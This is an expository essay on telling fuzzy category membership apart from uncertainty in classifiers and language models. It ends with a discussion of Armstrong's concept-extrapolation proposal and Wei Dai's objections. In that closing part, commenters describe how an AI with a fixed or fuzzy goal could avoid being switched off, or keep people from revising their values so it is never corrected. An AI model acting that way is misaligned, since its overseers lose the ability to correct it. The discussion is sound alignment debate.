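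Engineers can instead give each category its own yes-or-no score, using the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The animal with strong signs of both then gets 0.95 for "dog" and 0.95 for "wolf", and the tractor gets 0.05 for each. Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, recommends a similar approach to word meaning, in which a concept can be a classifier that separates the things the word applies to from everything else.

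Emerson contrasts separate yes-or-no scores for each word with models that represent a word by a probability distribution over things. "Animal" applies to more things than "dog", so its probability is spread more thinly, and a particular Labrador gets a lower value under "animal" than under "dog", even though it is fully both. With separate yes-or-no scores, the Labrador can score near 1 for both words.

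Changing the formula helps only if the labels change as well. By the derivation, each separate score approaches the share of annotators who said "yes" to that category. If annotators had to choose between "dog" and "wolf", those shares add up to 1, and so will the scores of a network that has learned them. Suppose instead that annotators answer two questions, "Is it a dog?" and "Is it a wolf?", and that for the wolfdog, 90 of 100 say "yes" to the first and 85 to the second. The scores can then approach 0.9 and 0.85, while the animal at dusk might still get 0.5 for each.

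Whether that separates the two photographs depends on how people answer. If half of them say "yes" to each question about the wolfdog, its scores will again match those for the animal at dusk. Two separate scores also don't record whether the same people said "yes" to both questions. To keep that information, we could train a softmax classifier on four exclusive answers: "only a dog", "only a wolf", "both" and "neither". The animal at dusk might get 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the wolfdog might get most of its score on "both". But ten categories have 1,024 combinations, and "both" doesn't distinguish an animal that is fully a dog and fully a wolf from one that is half of each.

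### A fuzzy classifier with the same output

Wolkenhauer shows in *Fuzzy vs Statistical Classifiers* that one classifier built from fuzzy sets makes the same decisions as a statistical one, although someone might expect a fuzzy classifier to output degrees of membership rather than probabilities.

The fuzzy classifier turns each training example into a rule. For a dog with a certain height and weight, the rule is "if the height is close to this and the weight is close to that, then the animal is a dog". "Close to" is a fuzzy category whose membership function is a bell-shaped curve. The classifier multiplies the degrees in each rule to find how strongly the rule applies, then takes an average of the rules' answers, weighted by these strengths. Suppose there are three training examples. The rules from two dogs apply to a new animal with strengths 0.8 and 0.2, and the rule from one wolf applies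 with strength 0.5. Its output for "dog" is

(0.8 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.67

The statistical classifier places a bell-shaped curve around each training example to estimate how common animals of each kind are at a given height and weight. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of "dog". If the curves have the same width as before, the two formulas differ only by a factor that is the same for every category. Both sets of outputs add up to 1 in this example, so the probability is also 0.67.

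The number is meant to measure different things in the fuzzy rules and the statistical method, but both calculate it from the labels on nearby examples. So neither classifier can distinguish wolfdogs from dim outlines whose labels are just as evenly divided.

### What disagreement between networks measures

The standard tools for estimating a classifier's uncertainty are meant to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A *deep ensemble*, for example, consists of several copies of a network trained independently from different random starting points. The copies tend to agree on photographs like those in the training set and may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

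A common calculation uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of scores is:

entropy = −sum of q log q

According to *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026), the total uncertainty is the entropy of the copies' average scores. The aleatoric part is the average of the individual copies' entropies, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part. Suppose four copies give the following scores for "dog", with "wolf" as the only alternative.

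| Photograph | Scores for "dog" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfdog | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Animal at dusk | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Hairless dog, unlike any in training | 0.95, 0.05, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The average score is 0.5 in every row. The ensemble correctly identifies the hairless dog as unfamiliar, but it can't separate the wolfdog from the dark photograph. Every copy learned from the same evenly divided labels, so they all output 0.5 for both. The aleatoric part is what remains after subtracting the disagreement between copies, and it contains both the wolfdog's fuzziness and the darkness of the photograph.

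If the training set contained only a few wolfdogs, the copies might disagree about them too. But adding more labelled wolfdogs would make the copies agree on 0.5, and the uncertainty would then be classed as aleatoric instead of epistemic. A large epistemic part therefore suggests that wolfdogs were rare in training, not that "dog" has a fuzzy boundary.

*Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* tests whether ensembles and other methods assign more uncertainty to difficult images of skin lesions. When testing one method, it uses the other four models to rate each image's difficulty, so that the method doesn't define its own test. This is a sensible way to find out whether a method can pick out images that deserve a second look. However, a sharp picture of a borderline lesion and a blurred picture of an ordinary mole could be equally difficult, and the test would not distinguish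 between them.

### Evidence as an imaginary count

An *evidential network* tries to estimate epistemic uncertainty without training several copies. For each category, it outputs an amount of evidence, which works like a count of labels on similar photographs. With K categories, a common version calculates

score for a category = (its evidence + 1) / (total evidence + K)

vacuity = K / (total evidence + K)

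Vacuity measures how little evidence there is. Suppose the network has 50 units of evidence for "dog" and 50 for "wolf". The score for "dog" is 51/102 = 0.5, and the vacuity is 2/102, or about 0.02. With no evidence, the score is still 0.5, but the vacuity is 1. Vacuity can therefore distinguish a familiar photograph with divided labels from an unfamiliar one, much as Dubois and Prade distinguished a coin tossed a million times from a coin we know nothing about.

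The wolfdog and the animal at dusk both resemble the well-tested coin. If the training set has many examples of each, with labels split evenly between "dog" and "wolf", both get 50 units for each label, so their scores and vacuities are identical.

The network uses the evidence to describe a range of possible scores, not to report a real count, and the range narrows as the evidence grows. If training minimises the average cross-entropy over that range, the loss is lowest when the range has no width, so training on the labels alone would increase the evidence without limit, even for an evenly divided photograph. Engineers add a second penalty to limit the evidence, and the vacuity depends partly on how strong that penalty is.

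### A quantity called "vagueness"

Some evidential methods report a separate quantity called "vagueness", which is the share of belief that the network assigns to sets of two or more categories. The term comes from subjective logic, a system for calculating with beliefs in which evidence can support a set of categories without favouring any one of them. For example, an annotator who can't tell whether the animal in a blurred photo is a dog or a wolf might label it "dog or wolf".

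In that example, only one category applies and the annotator doesn't know which, so "vagueness" here means what we have been calling uncertainty. The photograph taken at dusk should get a high value. The wolfdog would get one only if annotators also used the label "dog or wolf" for animals that are partly both. Even then, the network would give both photographs the same "vagueness" because, as Merten and colleagues found with their own annotations, a pair of labels doesn't show whether both apply or the annotator was unsure which one does.

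## Whether language models track degree of membership

Image classifiers can't distinguish the wolfdog from the animal seen at dusk because the people who label photographs usually have to pick one category. People who write about animals can use their own words. A breeder may write "he's half wolf", while someone walking home at dusk may write "it could have been a dog". A language model learns to predict the next word in texts like these, and different words tend to follow the two remarks. The breeder may then say which parent was the wolf, and the walker may mention the bad light. A model that treats the remarks alike will predict worse, so training should teach the model to tell them apart.

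This makes it plausible that language models represent partial membership differently from confidence. Checking this is hard because a model's answers are words with probabilities attached. Like a class score, a probability of 0.5 for "dog" could mean either that something is partly a dog or that the model is unsure whether it is one.

### Is "hot" the same as "very warm"?

*Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) reports an early test of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, in a version further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Misra and Rayz paired sentences such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" with sentences that called the room "freezing", "cold", "cool", "warm" or "hot", and varied the temperature, place and unit to make 13,410 pairs. Each pair's score was the probability the model gave to the second sentence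 following from the first. For the living room at 70 degrees, the scores were 0.93 for "cool", 0.90 for "warm", 0.71 for "hot" and 0.002 for "cold".

Zadeh proposed in 1972 that "very" squares a degree of membership, so a room that is warm to degree 0.8 is very warm to degree 0.64. Misra and Rayz tried 100 exponents between 1 and 8 to see which power of the "warm" scores came closest to the "hot" scores. The best exponent was near 2 for Fahrenheit, Celsius and temperatures without a unit, so the "hot" scores were roughly what Zadeh's rule gives for "very warm".

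The scores fit the squaring rule only loosely. In the living room at 70 degrees, "warm" scored 0.90, which gives 0.81 when squared, well above the 0.71 for "hot". In almost a quarter of the comparisons in Fahrenheit or without a unit, "warm" didn't score higher than "hot", although a room should always count as warm to at least the degree that it counts as very warm. The pattern failed for the cold words, and at 50 °C the model leaned more towards "cold" than "hot".

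Misra and Rayz warn that the scores are probabilities, not membership values. This matters because probabilities can produce the same squaring as fuzzy sets. Suppose everyone has a private cut-off for "warm" and 80% of people would call a certain room warm. The chance that two people picked at random would both call it warm is 0.8², or 0.64 again. The model had learned that temperature words apply more readily at some points on a scale than at others, but we can't tell from a curve of this shape whether the scale measures membership or how people use the words.

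### Typical birds and typical dogs

Later studies compared language models with human data on categories from the 1970s. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 things in 34 categories, including those that McCloskey and Glucksberg had used. They used the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words.

They first clustered the items by the similarity of their embeddings and compared the clusters with the human categories. On their measure of agreement, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means a perfect match. On average, the models scored about 0.45 with their input embeddings and about 0.55 with embeddings from each model's best layer. BERT, an older model, scored 0.60, as good as models a hundred times its size.

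The next test was whether the embedding for "robin" is closer to the one for "bird" than the embedding for "penguin" is, as people's typicality ratings would suggest. The correlation with those ratings was weak, below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT, and the layers that separated the categories best did worse on typicality.

Shani and colleagues conclude that the models capture the boundaries of categories but miss much of the structure inside them. Their methods can't show whether the models represent partial membership. The clustering puts each thing in exactly one cluster, so a wolfdog would have to go with either the dogs or the wolves, and typicality isn't the same as degree of membership. The answers about membership that McCloskey and Glucksberg collected would be more useful, but Shani and colleagues describe them both as ratings of "membership certainty" and as evidence that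 membership is graded, and a test would have to separate those two readings.

In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) studied narrower categories by asking 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, glasses and fir trees. They gave eight models the same task. The five dogs that people named most readily were the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. One model's top five had a beagle and a husky in place of the dachshund and chihuahua. Dogs were an easy case, and across all 187 things even the best model's leading examples matched people's only about a quarter of the time.

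The models did better when they only had to recognise a typical example. For each category, Pedrotti and colleagues took the examples that people thought of most and least readily, put each into a sentence of the form "X is a type of dog", and checked which sentence the model treated as more likely. Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, with 70 billion parameters, favoured the example people thought of most readily in 73% of categories with at most five common examples, but in only 61% of those with more than ten.

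This test is even further from partial membership than the one with robins, since a sentence can be unsurprising just because its words often occur together. The result also depends heavily on how researchers test a model. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings were comparable to people's, whereas comparisons of older embeddings had matched people poorly. A model whose embeddings correlate weakly with people's ratings may therefore still store the information in another form.

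### How many horses are "many"?

A photograph of 30 horses with the sentence "There are many horses in the image" is a better comparison with the wolfdog in daylight. The horses are in plain view, but "many" has no sharp boundary. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 human ratings of such sentences for 1,089 photographs, each showing 2 to 100 objects of some kind. The sentences used "few", "a few", "some", "many", "a lot of" or no quantity word. People moved a slider from "completely inaccurate" to "completely accurate", so they could rate a sentence as about half accurate without saying that they were unsure.

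Wong and colleagues tested five models that take both pictures and text. They first measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence as a description of the amount in the picture. Later they gave the model a list of all the sentences for a picture and measured how likely it was to choose each one. The table gives the correlation with the human ratings for sentences with "many".

| Model | Probability of producing the sentence | Probability of choosing it from a list |
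|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Molmo | −0.17 | 0.28 |
| InstructBLIP | −0.01 | −0.01 |

In another experiment, Wong and colleagues asked the models to rate each sentence's accuracy from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. InstructBLIP and a fifth model, BLIP-2, mostly failed to reply with a number. The other three nearly always gave a number close to 0 or 100. Averaged over many pictures, their ratings for "many" still rose smoothly with the number of objects, much as people's did. But a model that answers 100 for half the pictures of 30 horses and 0 for the rest has an average of 50 without ever rating a sentence as half accurate. Averages of people's yes-or-no answers can likewise fall in the middle even though no single answer does.

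The ratings were also unrelated to the probabilities with which the same models produced the sentences. Wong and colleagues suggest that later training to follow instructions may have disturbed the models' probabilities. Whatever the cause, the rating and the probability can't both be the model's degree of membership for "many", and the results don't show that either is.

A middling number could also reflect a failure to count. Models of this kind count badly. Even when a picture is clear to a person, a model may be unable to tell whether it shows 15 horses or 50. It may then be unsure whether "many" applies, even if it has a precise idea of how many horses that takes.

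### Neither true nor false

Written descriptions avoid this problem because they can state all the facts. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) described groups whose members differed, such as five hearts on a card, three of them red and two not. They asked seven models to judge "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red" as "True", "False" or "Neither". They left out "Unknown" because no information was missing. Adults often judge both sentences to be neither completely true nor completely false.

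No model answered "Neither" to both sentences in more than 15 of the 100 scenarios, and the average was 5. The models answered "Neither" to 40% of the positive sentences but only 8% of the negative ones, 84% of which they called false. They could handle the facts, since they were almost always right about sentences with "all" and about groups whose members were alike.

Explaining the rule to the models had mixed effects. One model recognised the gap in 56 scenarios, up from 1, but another called both sentences false in 99 scenarios, up from 54. Asking the models to reason step by step made their answers worse, because they tended to restate "the hearts" as "all the hearts" and then reject the sentence.

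These models seem to avoid in-between verdicts even when nothing is hidden. However, every heart on the card is definitely red or definitely not, so the difficulty comes from how plurals work, not from a fuzzy category boundary. "Neither" is also a single answer with no degrees. But how often the models gave each answer depended on the group's make-up. They answered "Neither" to the positive sentence 56% of the time when about half the members had the property and 30% to 34% of the time otherwise. They accepted the sentence 25% of the time when all but one member had the property and 9% of the time when about half did. All seven models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, so larger ones may behave differently.

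### What "70% a dog" expresses

If a model replies that an animal is "70% a dog", it may be stating a degree of membership or a level of confidence. Researchers who study such statements nearly always assume confidence. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) defines the uncertainty that an answer expresses as

1 − (the probability a listener would give the statement after hearing the answer)

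A listener who hears "maybe it's a dog" might give "it's a dog" a probability of 0.5, which makes the expressed uncertainty 0.5. A listener who hears "it's exactly half dog" might also give 0.5 if she has to name a probability. By the definition, the second speaker expresses as much uncertainty as the first, even though the second speaker has no doubt. This problem doesn't arise in the paper's example, whether Bournemouth is the 29th largest city in England, because that question has a definite answer.

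Experiments on stated confidence usually vary the evidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses short stories that either do or don't settle a yes-or-no question, and compares three ways a model can show doubt. It can write "might" instead of "is", reply that it doesn't know, or give a low number on a scale from 1 to 5. This design would suit the animal at dusk but not the wolfdog, because a story could contain every fact about the wolfdog and still not support a plain "yes" or "no".

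Words that express confidence are themselves vague. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. So when a model writes "it's possibly a dog", we can't tell exactly how confident it is, even if we know that "possibly" expresses confidence rather than degree of membership.

Numbers look more precise, but a model may have picked them up from its training text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that stated confidence scores imitate how people write and don't reflect the model's uncertainty, whether epistemic or aleatoric. The same could be true of stated degrees of membership. A model that has read many times that a first-generation wolfdog is half wolf can write "50%" without assessing how well the animal fits the category.

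*Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) comes closer to what we need, because it distinguishes vagueness from ignorance and predicts different answers for each. It gives each statement values for truth, falsity and indeterminacy. For "The number of stars in the universe is even", it predicts very high indeterminacy and low truth. For the claim that John is tall because he is 1.75 metres tall, it predicts high truth and moderate indeterminacy. But the two statements also differ in subject, and only the second contains an inference, so if a model gave them different values, we couldn't tell which difference was responsible. The comparison should use the same category for both vagueness and ignorance.

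### What a half-strength feature encodes

Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations instead of its statements. At each layer, a model turns its input into a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. According to a widely held hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, called a feature, and the distance along that direction gives the feature's strength. If a text about a wolfdog activates a "dog" feature at half its usual strength, we might read this as a degree of membership of 0.5.

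Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that what a feature's activation strength means depends on the concept. For properties that come in degrees, such as loudness or redness, strength tends to follow how much of the property is present. For individual things and all-or-nothing properties, it roughly shows how strongly the input suggests the thing or makes it prominent. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, which can also respond weakly to similar bridges. That weak response can't indicate partial membership, since no other bridge is partly the Golden Gate Bridge.

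This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't help with "dog", because people disagree about whether being a dog comes in degrees. Kosko would read the half-strength feature as half-membership, while Williamson, who thinks "dog" has a sharp boundary, would read it as inconclusive evidence. Beckmann and Queloz offer the distinction as a way of interpreting features and cite no experiment that tests it.

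A feature's strength also has no natural maximum. When researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude said it was itself the Golden Gate Bridge. Degree of membership can't exceed 1, so to convert strengths into degrees, someone has to decide which strength counts as 1.

A feature can also be partly active because its direction overlaps with another feature's, regardless of membership or evidence. Models store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. If the directions for "dog" and "wolf" are 60 degrees apart, a text that activates "wolf" at strength 1 and contains nothing about dogs still has a strength of cos 60° = 0.5 along the "dog" direction. Most pairs of features are probably much closer to a right angle, and at 88 degrees the overlap is only 0.03. But related concepts like these may well be stored closer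 together.

Some concepts don't lie along a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle, where distance along one line would have no simple meaning. The survey also warns that evidence of one concept lying along a straight line isn't evidence that another does. Anyone interpreting the strength of a "dog" feature would first have to check that the model represents "dog" along a straight line.

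### A clear wolfdog and an obscured dog

None of these studies varies a thing's degree of membership in a category separately from how much information the model has about it. An experiment could vary the two separately by using photographs of dogs, wolves and wolfdogs of known ancestry, each in several versions from full daylight to near darkness. The researchers would pick dark pictures for which the model scores "dog" and "wolf" equally, so that a clear wolfdog and an obscured dog both get about 0.5 for "dog".

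Asking for one degree and one confidence rating, as Estes asked his students, would be a start. But a model that answers "50" for the obscured dog may be averaging 0 and 100, so it would be better to have it divide 100 points among several possible degrees. A model that keeps partial membership apart from doubt might answer like this:

| Degree to which the animal is a dog | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
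|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wolfdog | 0 | 5 | 90 | 5 | 0 |
| Obscured dog | 48 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 48 |

Both rows average 0.5, but the variance is about 0.006 for the wolfdog and 0.24 for the obscured dog. A model that used only one quantity for both cases would produce two similar rows. The researchers could then show the model the daylight version of the dark picture. The points for the dog should move to 1, while those for the wolfdog should stay where they were.

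The model might produce the first row just because texts about wolfdogs often contain the word "half". To rule this out, the researchers could invent a category, teach it to the model with clear examples, and test the model on mixtures that no text has described. They should also include dark photographs of wolfdogs, for which a good answer would leave some points at 0.5 and spread the rest towards both ends.

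The same pictures would help to interpret a "dog" feature. Its strength should fall as a photograph of an ordinary Labrador gets darker if it measures evidence, and as the share of wolf ancestry rises in equally clear photographs if it measures membership. It may well do both. The feature alone then couldn't distinguish a dark photograph of a Labrador from a clear one of a wolfdog, and researchers would have to look for a second quantity that changes with the light but not with the ancestry. Features for a model's confidence in its own answers are candidates, and Beckmann and Queloz mention work that seems to have found some. Forcing such a feature up or down should change how sure the model says it is about the wolfdog without changing its answer of "half".

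A model that passed all these tests would have distinguished the wolfdog from the animal at dusk, which no ordinary class score does. The results still wouldn't settle whether the wolfdog's 0.5 is a probability. The model learned the word "dog" from people's writing, so the 0.5 could be an estimate of the fraction of those people who would call the wolfdog a dog.

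## What to do with a borderline case

The wolfdog and the animal seen at dusk can both get 0.5 for "dog", but someone who has to find them homes should treat them differently. We can see why by comparing how good each available action is, including finding out more.

### One score, two decisions

Suppose a rescue service can send an animal to a dog shelter, a wolf sanctuary or a facility for hybrids. The service rates how well each place suits each kind of animal on a scale from 0 to 1.

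| | Dog | Wolf | Wolfdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog shelter | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wolf sanctuary | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hybrid facility | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose also that the animal at dusk is equally likely to be a dog or a wolf and can't be anything else. The shelter and the sanctuary then score 0.5 each on average, and the hybrid facility scores 0.3. With a DNA test, the service could send the animal to the right place and score 1. The value of a test is

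(average score of the best choice after each result) − (score of the best choice without the test)

which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 here. If the test gave the right answer only 90% of the time, it would be worth 0.4.

For the known wolfdog, the shelter and the sanctuary also score 0.5, but the hybrid facility scores 0.8 and is the best choice. A DNA test would be worth nothing, because it would only confirm the breeder's papers and the service would still make the same choice.

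A program that receives only the 0.5 can't take advantage of this. Suppose half of the animals with that score are known wolfdogs, the other half are dogs and wolves seen at dusk, and each test subtracts 0.3 from the value of the result. If the service tests them all, it averages 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If it tests only the animals seen at dusk, it gets 0.7 for those and 0.8 for the wolfdogs, an average of 0.75.

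An animal seen at dusk might be a dog, a wolf, or a wolfdog, which has a degree of membership in "dog" of 0.5. If a dog and a wolf are equally likely, the average degree of membership is 0.5 regardless of the probability of a wolfdog, but the best decision changes with that probability.

| Chance of a wolfdog | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter or sanctuary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
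| Hybrid facility | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Best choice after a test | 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| Value of the test | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0 |

Without a test, the hybrid facility is the best guess once the probability that the animal is a wolfdog exceeds 0.4. The test still has some value until that probability reaches 1.

### Finding out, handing over and drawing a line

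When we are uncertain about an animal, we should find out more if the information is worth the effort of getting it. Otherwise, we can hand the decision to someone who knows more, or choose the option with the best average score.

When the category is fuzzy and we already know the facts about the animal, we have other options. We can set a boundary, for example by counting any animal with at least half dog ancestry as a dog. Another shelter could set a different boundary without making a mistake, but stating the boundary lets people know what to expect. We can act by degree, as the hybrid facility does by providing for animals in between. Or we can leave the case open by writing "first-generation wolfdog" on the form and deciding between "dog" and "wolf" only when something depends on it.

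Engineers often let a classifier abstain, which means that it refers difficult cases to a person. If a wrong label is five times as bad as asking a person, the classifier should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 0.2, so whenever its top score is below 0.8. It would then refer both of our photographs. The person labelling the animal at dusk needs evidence that the classifier lacks, since anyone who sees only the same dark photograph will have to guess too. The wolfdog instead requires someone with the authority to decide where the line between dogs and wolves goes. A shelter might therefore send the dusk photograph to a vet and the wolfdog photograph to its manager.

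People who disagree about what the wolfdog's 0.5 means can mostly agree that there is no reason to pay for a test to settle whether it is a dog. Williamson would agree because he thinks no test can find the cut-off for "dog". If the 0.5 is the chance that a speaker will say "dog", though, the shelter can learn more by asking more speakers, which could be useful if it wants to know whether families looking for a dog would take the animal home.

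### The same decision without degrees

A defender of probability can point out that we chose between the three places without using a degree of membership. The 0.5 for a wolfdog in a dog shelter measures how well the shelter suits the animal, and staff could check it by seeing how wolfdogs get on there. If they got on badly, the figure might be 0.2, although the animals would still be half dog, so the degree of membership would be a poor guide to the decision. Bezdek's traveller also needs to know what each liquid would do to her, not just how drinkable it is.

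This reply seems right whenever we can say how good each outcome would be for every possible animal. It's less helpful when the goal is stated in words. Suppose the council pays the shelter to "take in stray dogs". The shelter may know everything about the wolfdog, including how it would fare in each place, and still not know whether the contract covers it. If the council discussed wolfdogs when it wrote the contract, the shelter can look up what it decided. If nobody thought of them, someone has to choose how the contract applies before we can say how good each outcome would be.

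### Goals that an AI has to learn from examples

The same difficulty arises for an AI whose makers can't define exactly what they want. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking what we care about once people aim at it. For example, an owner who wants a successful company may reward managers for raising the share price and get only a high share price. Armstrong thinks the problem is slightly different with an AI, because what we want is hard to define as well as hard to measure, and the AI pursues whatever definition we give it.

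He imagines a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses a point for every turn it takes. It runs over babies on its way. If its makers take off 100 points for each baby, it avoids the babies but crushes some vases, which the makers also valued but forgot to mention. Each time they ban something, the robot does the nearest thing they haven't banned.

Armstrong would have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things it shouldn't crush. From other examples, it might estimate that people value about one object in six, at a tenth of the value of a baby. A nine-turn route over two unknown objects then has an expected score of

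−9 − 10 × (2/6) = −12.3

People may also underestimate how many objects they value. If they keep raising their estimate, from one object in twelve to one in nine and then one in six, the robot can expect further increases and use one in three. The nine-turn route would then score −15.7. Suppose an eleven-turn route crosses only one object. Its score would fall from −12.7 on the old estimate to −14.3 on the new one, so the robot would now take the longer route.

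So far, this is ordinary uncertainty, because people value certain objects and the robot doesn't know which. In the comments, Wei Dai, who often writes about AI safety, compared the proposal to earlier attempts to make an AI *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it, since they probably know something it doesn't. But it would do better to learn everything it can by watching them and then carry on alone. An AI that expects to reach that point has a reason to avoid being switched off now. Jessica Taylor had examined several ways of making an AI uncertain about human goals and, according to Wei Dai's summary, found that none of them solved this problem.

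Armstrong replied that part of what he had called uncertainty was better described as fuzziness. Knowing everything about the universe, logic and human brains would not remove it.

### A hundred simulated opinions

He explained this in a follow-up post with an example from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Total utilitarians add up everyone's wellbeing, while average utilitarians divide the sum by the number of people. In the example, a woman has never thought about population ethics, and we run 100 reasonable simulations in which she learns about it, each with a slightly different presentation. She endorses total utilitarianism in 45 runs, average utilitarianism in 15, and a compromise between them in 40.

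Armstrong says that we then know everything about her potential opinions, and that it is up to us how to turn them into her "actual" opinion. We could round them off to total utilitarianism, since it won the most runs. We could put the three theories on a common scale and add them with weights of 45, 15 and 40, or with equal weights. Or we could use a smooth minimum, which depends mostly on whichever theory gives the lowest score. Suppose three policies score as follows, with the plain minimum used in place of the smooth one.

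| Policy | Total | Average | Compromise | Weights 45, 15, 40 | Equal weights | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.5 |

Rounding off favours policy A, the weights from the simulations favour B, and the other two methods favour C. We couldn't work out which method to use by learning more about the woman.

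Someone with a credence of 0.45 in total utilitarianism, 0.15 in average utilitarianism and 0.40 in the compromise would calculate the same weighted sum for each policy. So the calculation alone doesn't show whether the weights express uncertainty or fuzziness. But an uncertain person has a reason to pay for more research, and in this case there is nothing left to research.

The weights are less reliable than they look, because they depend on which presentations we count as reasonable. If we added 50 runs that all began with the best argument for average utilitarianism, the shares would probably change. Fine's sharpenings had the same problem, since the wolfdog's degree depended on how we counted them.

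The example is also closer to ambiguity than to vagueness, because it involves three separate theories rather than one theory with an unclear boundary. But when a word is ambiguous, we can ask the speaker what she meant, whereas this woman has no opinion yet.

### Choices about how to extend a concept

Zadeh used "fuzziness" to describe a category, while Armstrong uses it slightly differently, to describe how an AI resolves cases that its examples leave open. The AI might draw the boundary of "dog" tightly or loosely around its training photographs, and it might force an unclear animal into one category or leave it in between.

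Engineers make many other choices that affect how a classifier goes beyond its examples, such as the size of the network and which photographs to include. Armstrong calls these extrapolation choices. Copying human labels isn't always the best one, because an AI learning what "dog" means from those labels sometimes has to disagree with them. Armstrong and his colleagues consistently misidentified a photograph of a cat, but a good enough AI might find the cat-like features they missed. People might also label a photograph of a friend "dog" if she is holding a sign that says her kidnappers will free her in return.

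He uses the term *extrapolation desiderata* for the properties we would want these choices to have. One is that tiny changes to a picture shouldn't make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. He is asking for a lot, since an AI would ideally have recognised this as an error before any person had thought of it.

Armstrong first wrote that we could avoid Goodhart problems if the AI correctly modelled our uncertainty and overconfidence. He later replaced these with our fuzziness and our extrapolation desiderata. The table of policies suggests why this change might help. An AI that simplifies the woman's views to total utilitarianism will choose policy A, which is the worst possible policy by the standard of average utilitarianism. An AI that keeps all three theories in its goal has a reason to avoid such extremes.

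Armstrong later developed the idea under the name "concept extrapolation". In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says some concepts have only one natural extension. A car in a new colour is still a car. But the old idea of temperature extends in at least two ways, to the quantity in physics and to the feeling of being hot or cold. He doesn't think human values have a "true essence" for an AI to discover.

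He also describes an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When it later meets unsmiling people marked "happy", it should detect that the face and the word no longer match and produce a candidate goal for each. An AI that had learned "dog" from ordinary pets could do the same with an animal that has a wolf's ancestry and a dog's behaviour. It could report that "dog" might refer to ancestry or behaviour and prompt us to choose the one we care about.

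### Would the fuzziness ever go away?

Wei Dai asked whether the AI would be stuck with a fuzzy goal forever. Armstrong answered that the fuzziness would never be fully resolved. Wei Dai thought this could be enormously wasteful, because the AI would spend resources on values that we might have but don't. He added that it would have no reason to help us make up our minds. If we settled on average utilitarianism, say, our goal would differ from the AI's mixture of values, and we would want to change the AI or switch it off. The AI would therefore try to stop us from settling on a goal. Fuzziness could keep us safe only if we could already make the AI accept correction, and in that case most of the safety would come from our ability to correct it.

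Armstrong replied that a known loss can be worth accepting to avoid the likely disaster of maximising the wrong thing. If people gain less and less from each extra unit of resources, dividing the resources among several theories loses relatively little. He also said he was not offering a design for a corrigible AI, and that "uncertainty" and "fuzziness" might not be the best words for how an AI draws its own boundaries.

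Wei Dai's point about waste assumes that we have real values that the mixture misses, which Armstrong denies. Wei Dai's point about correction doesn't depend on that assumption. An AI that always maximises the same 45, 15 and 40 mixture has a fixed goal, and has as much reason to protect that goal as an AI with any other fixed goal. Armstrong seems right that fuzziness can remain even with complete information, but this doesn't make the AI any more willing to let us change our minds.

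A commenter on the follow-up post raised a different problem, which is that people are inconsistent. Someone might act like a total utilitarian on some days and an average utilitarian on others. A weighted mixture of the two might be a reasonable goal for the AI, but it would be a bad model of that person, because she never acts on it. Armstrong answered that he was deriving values from people's partial models of the world, not from their behaviour.

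### When a language model has to apply "harmful"

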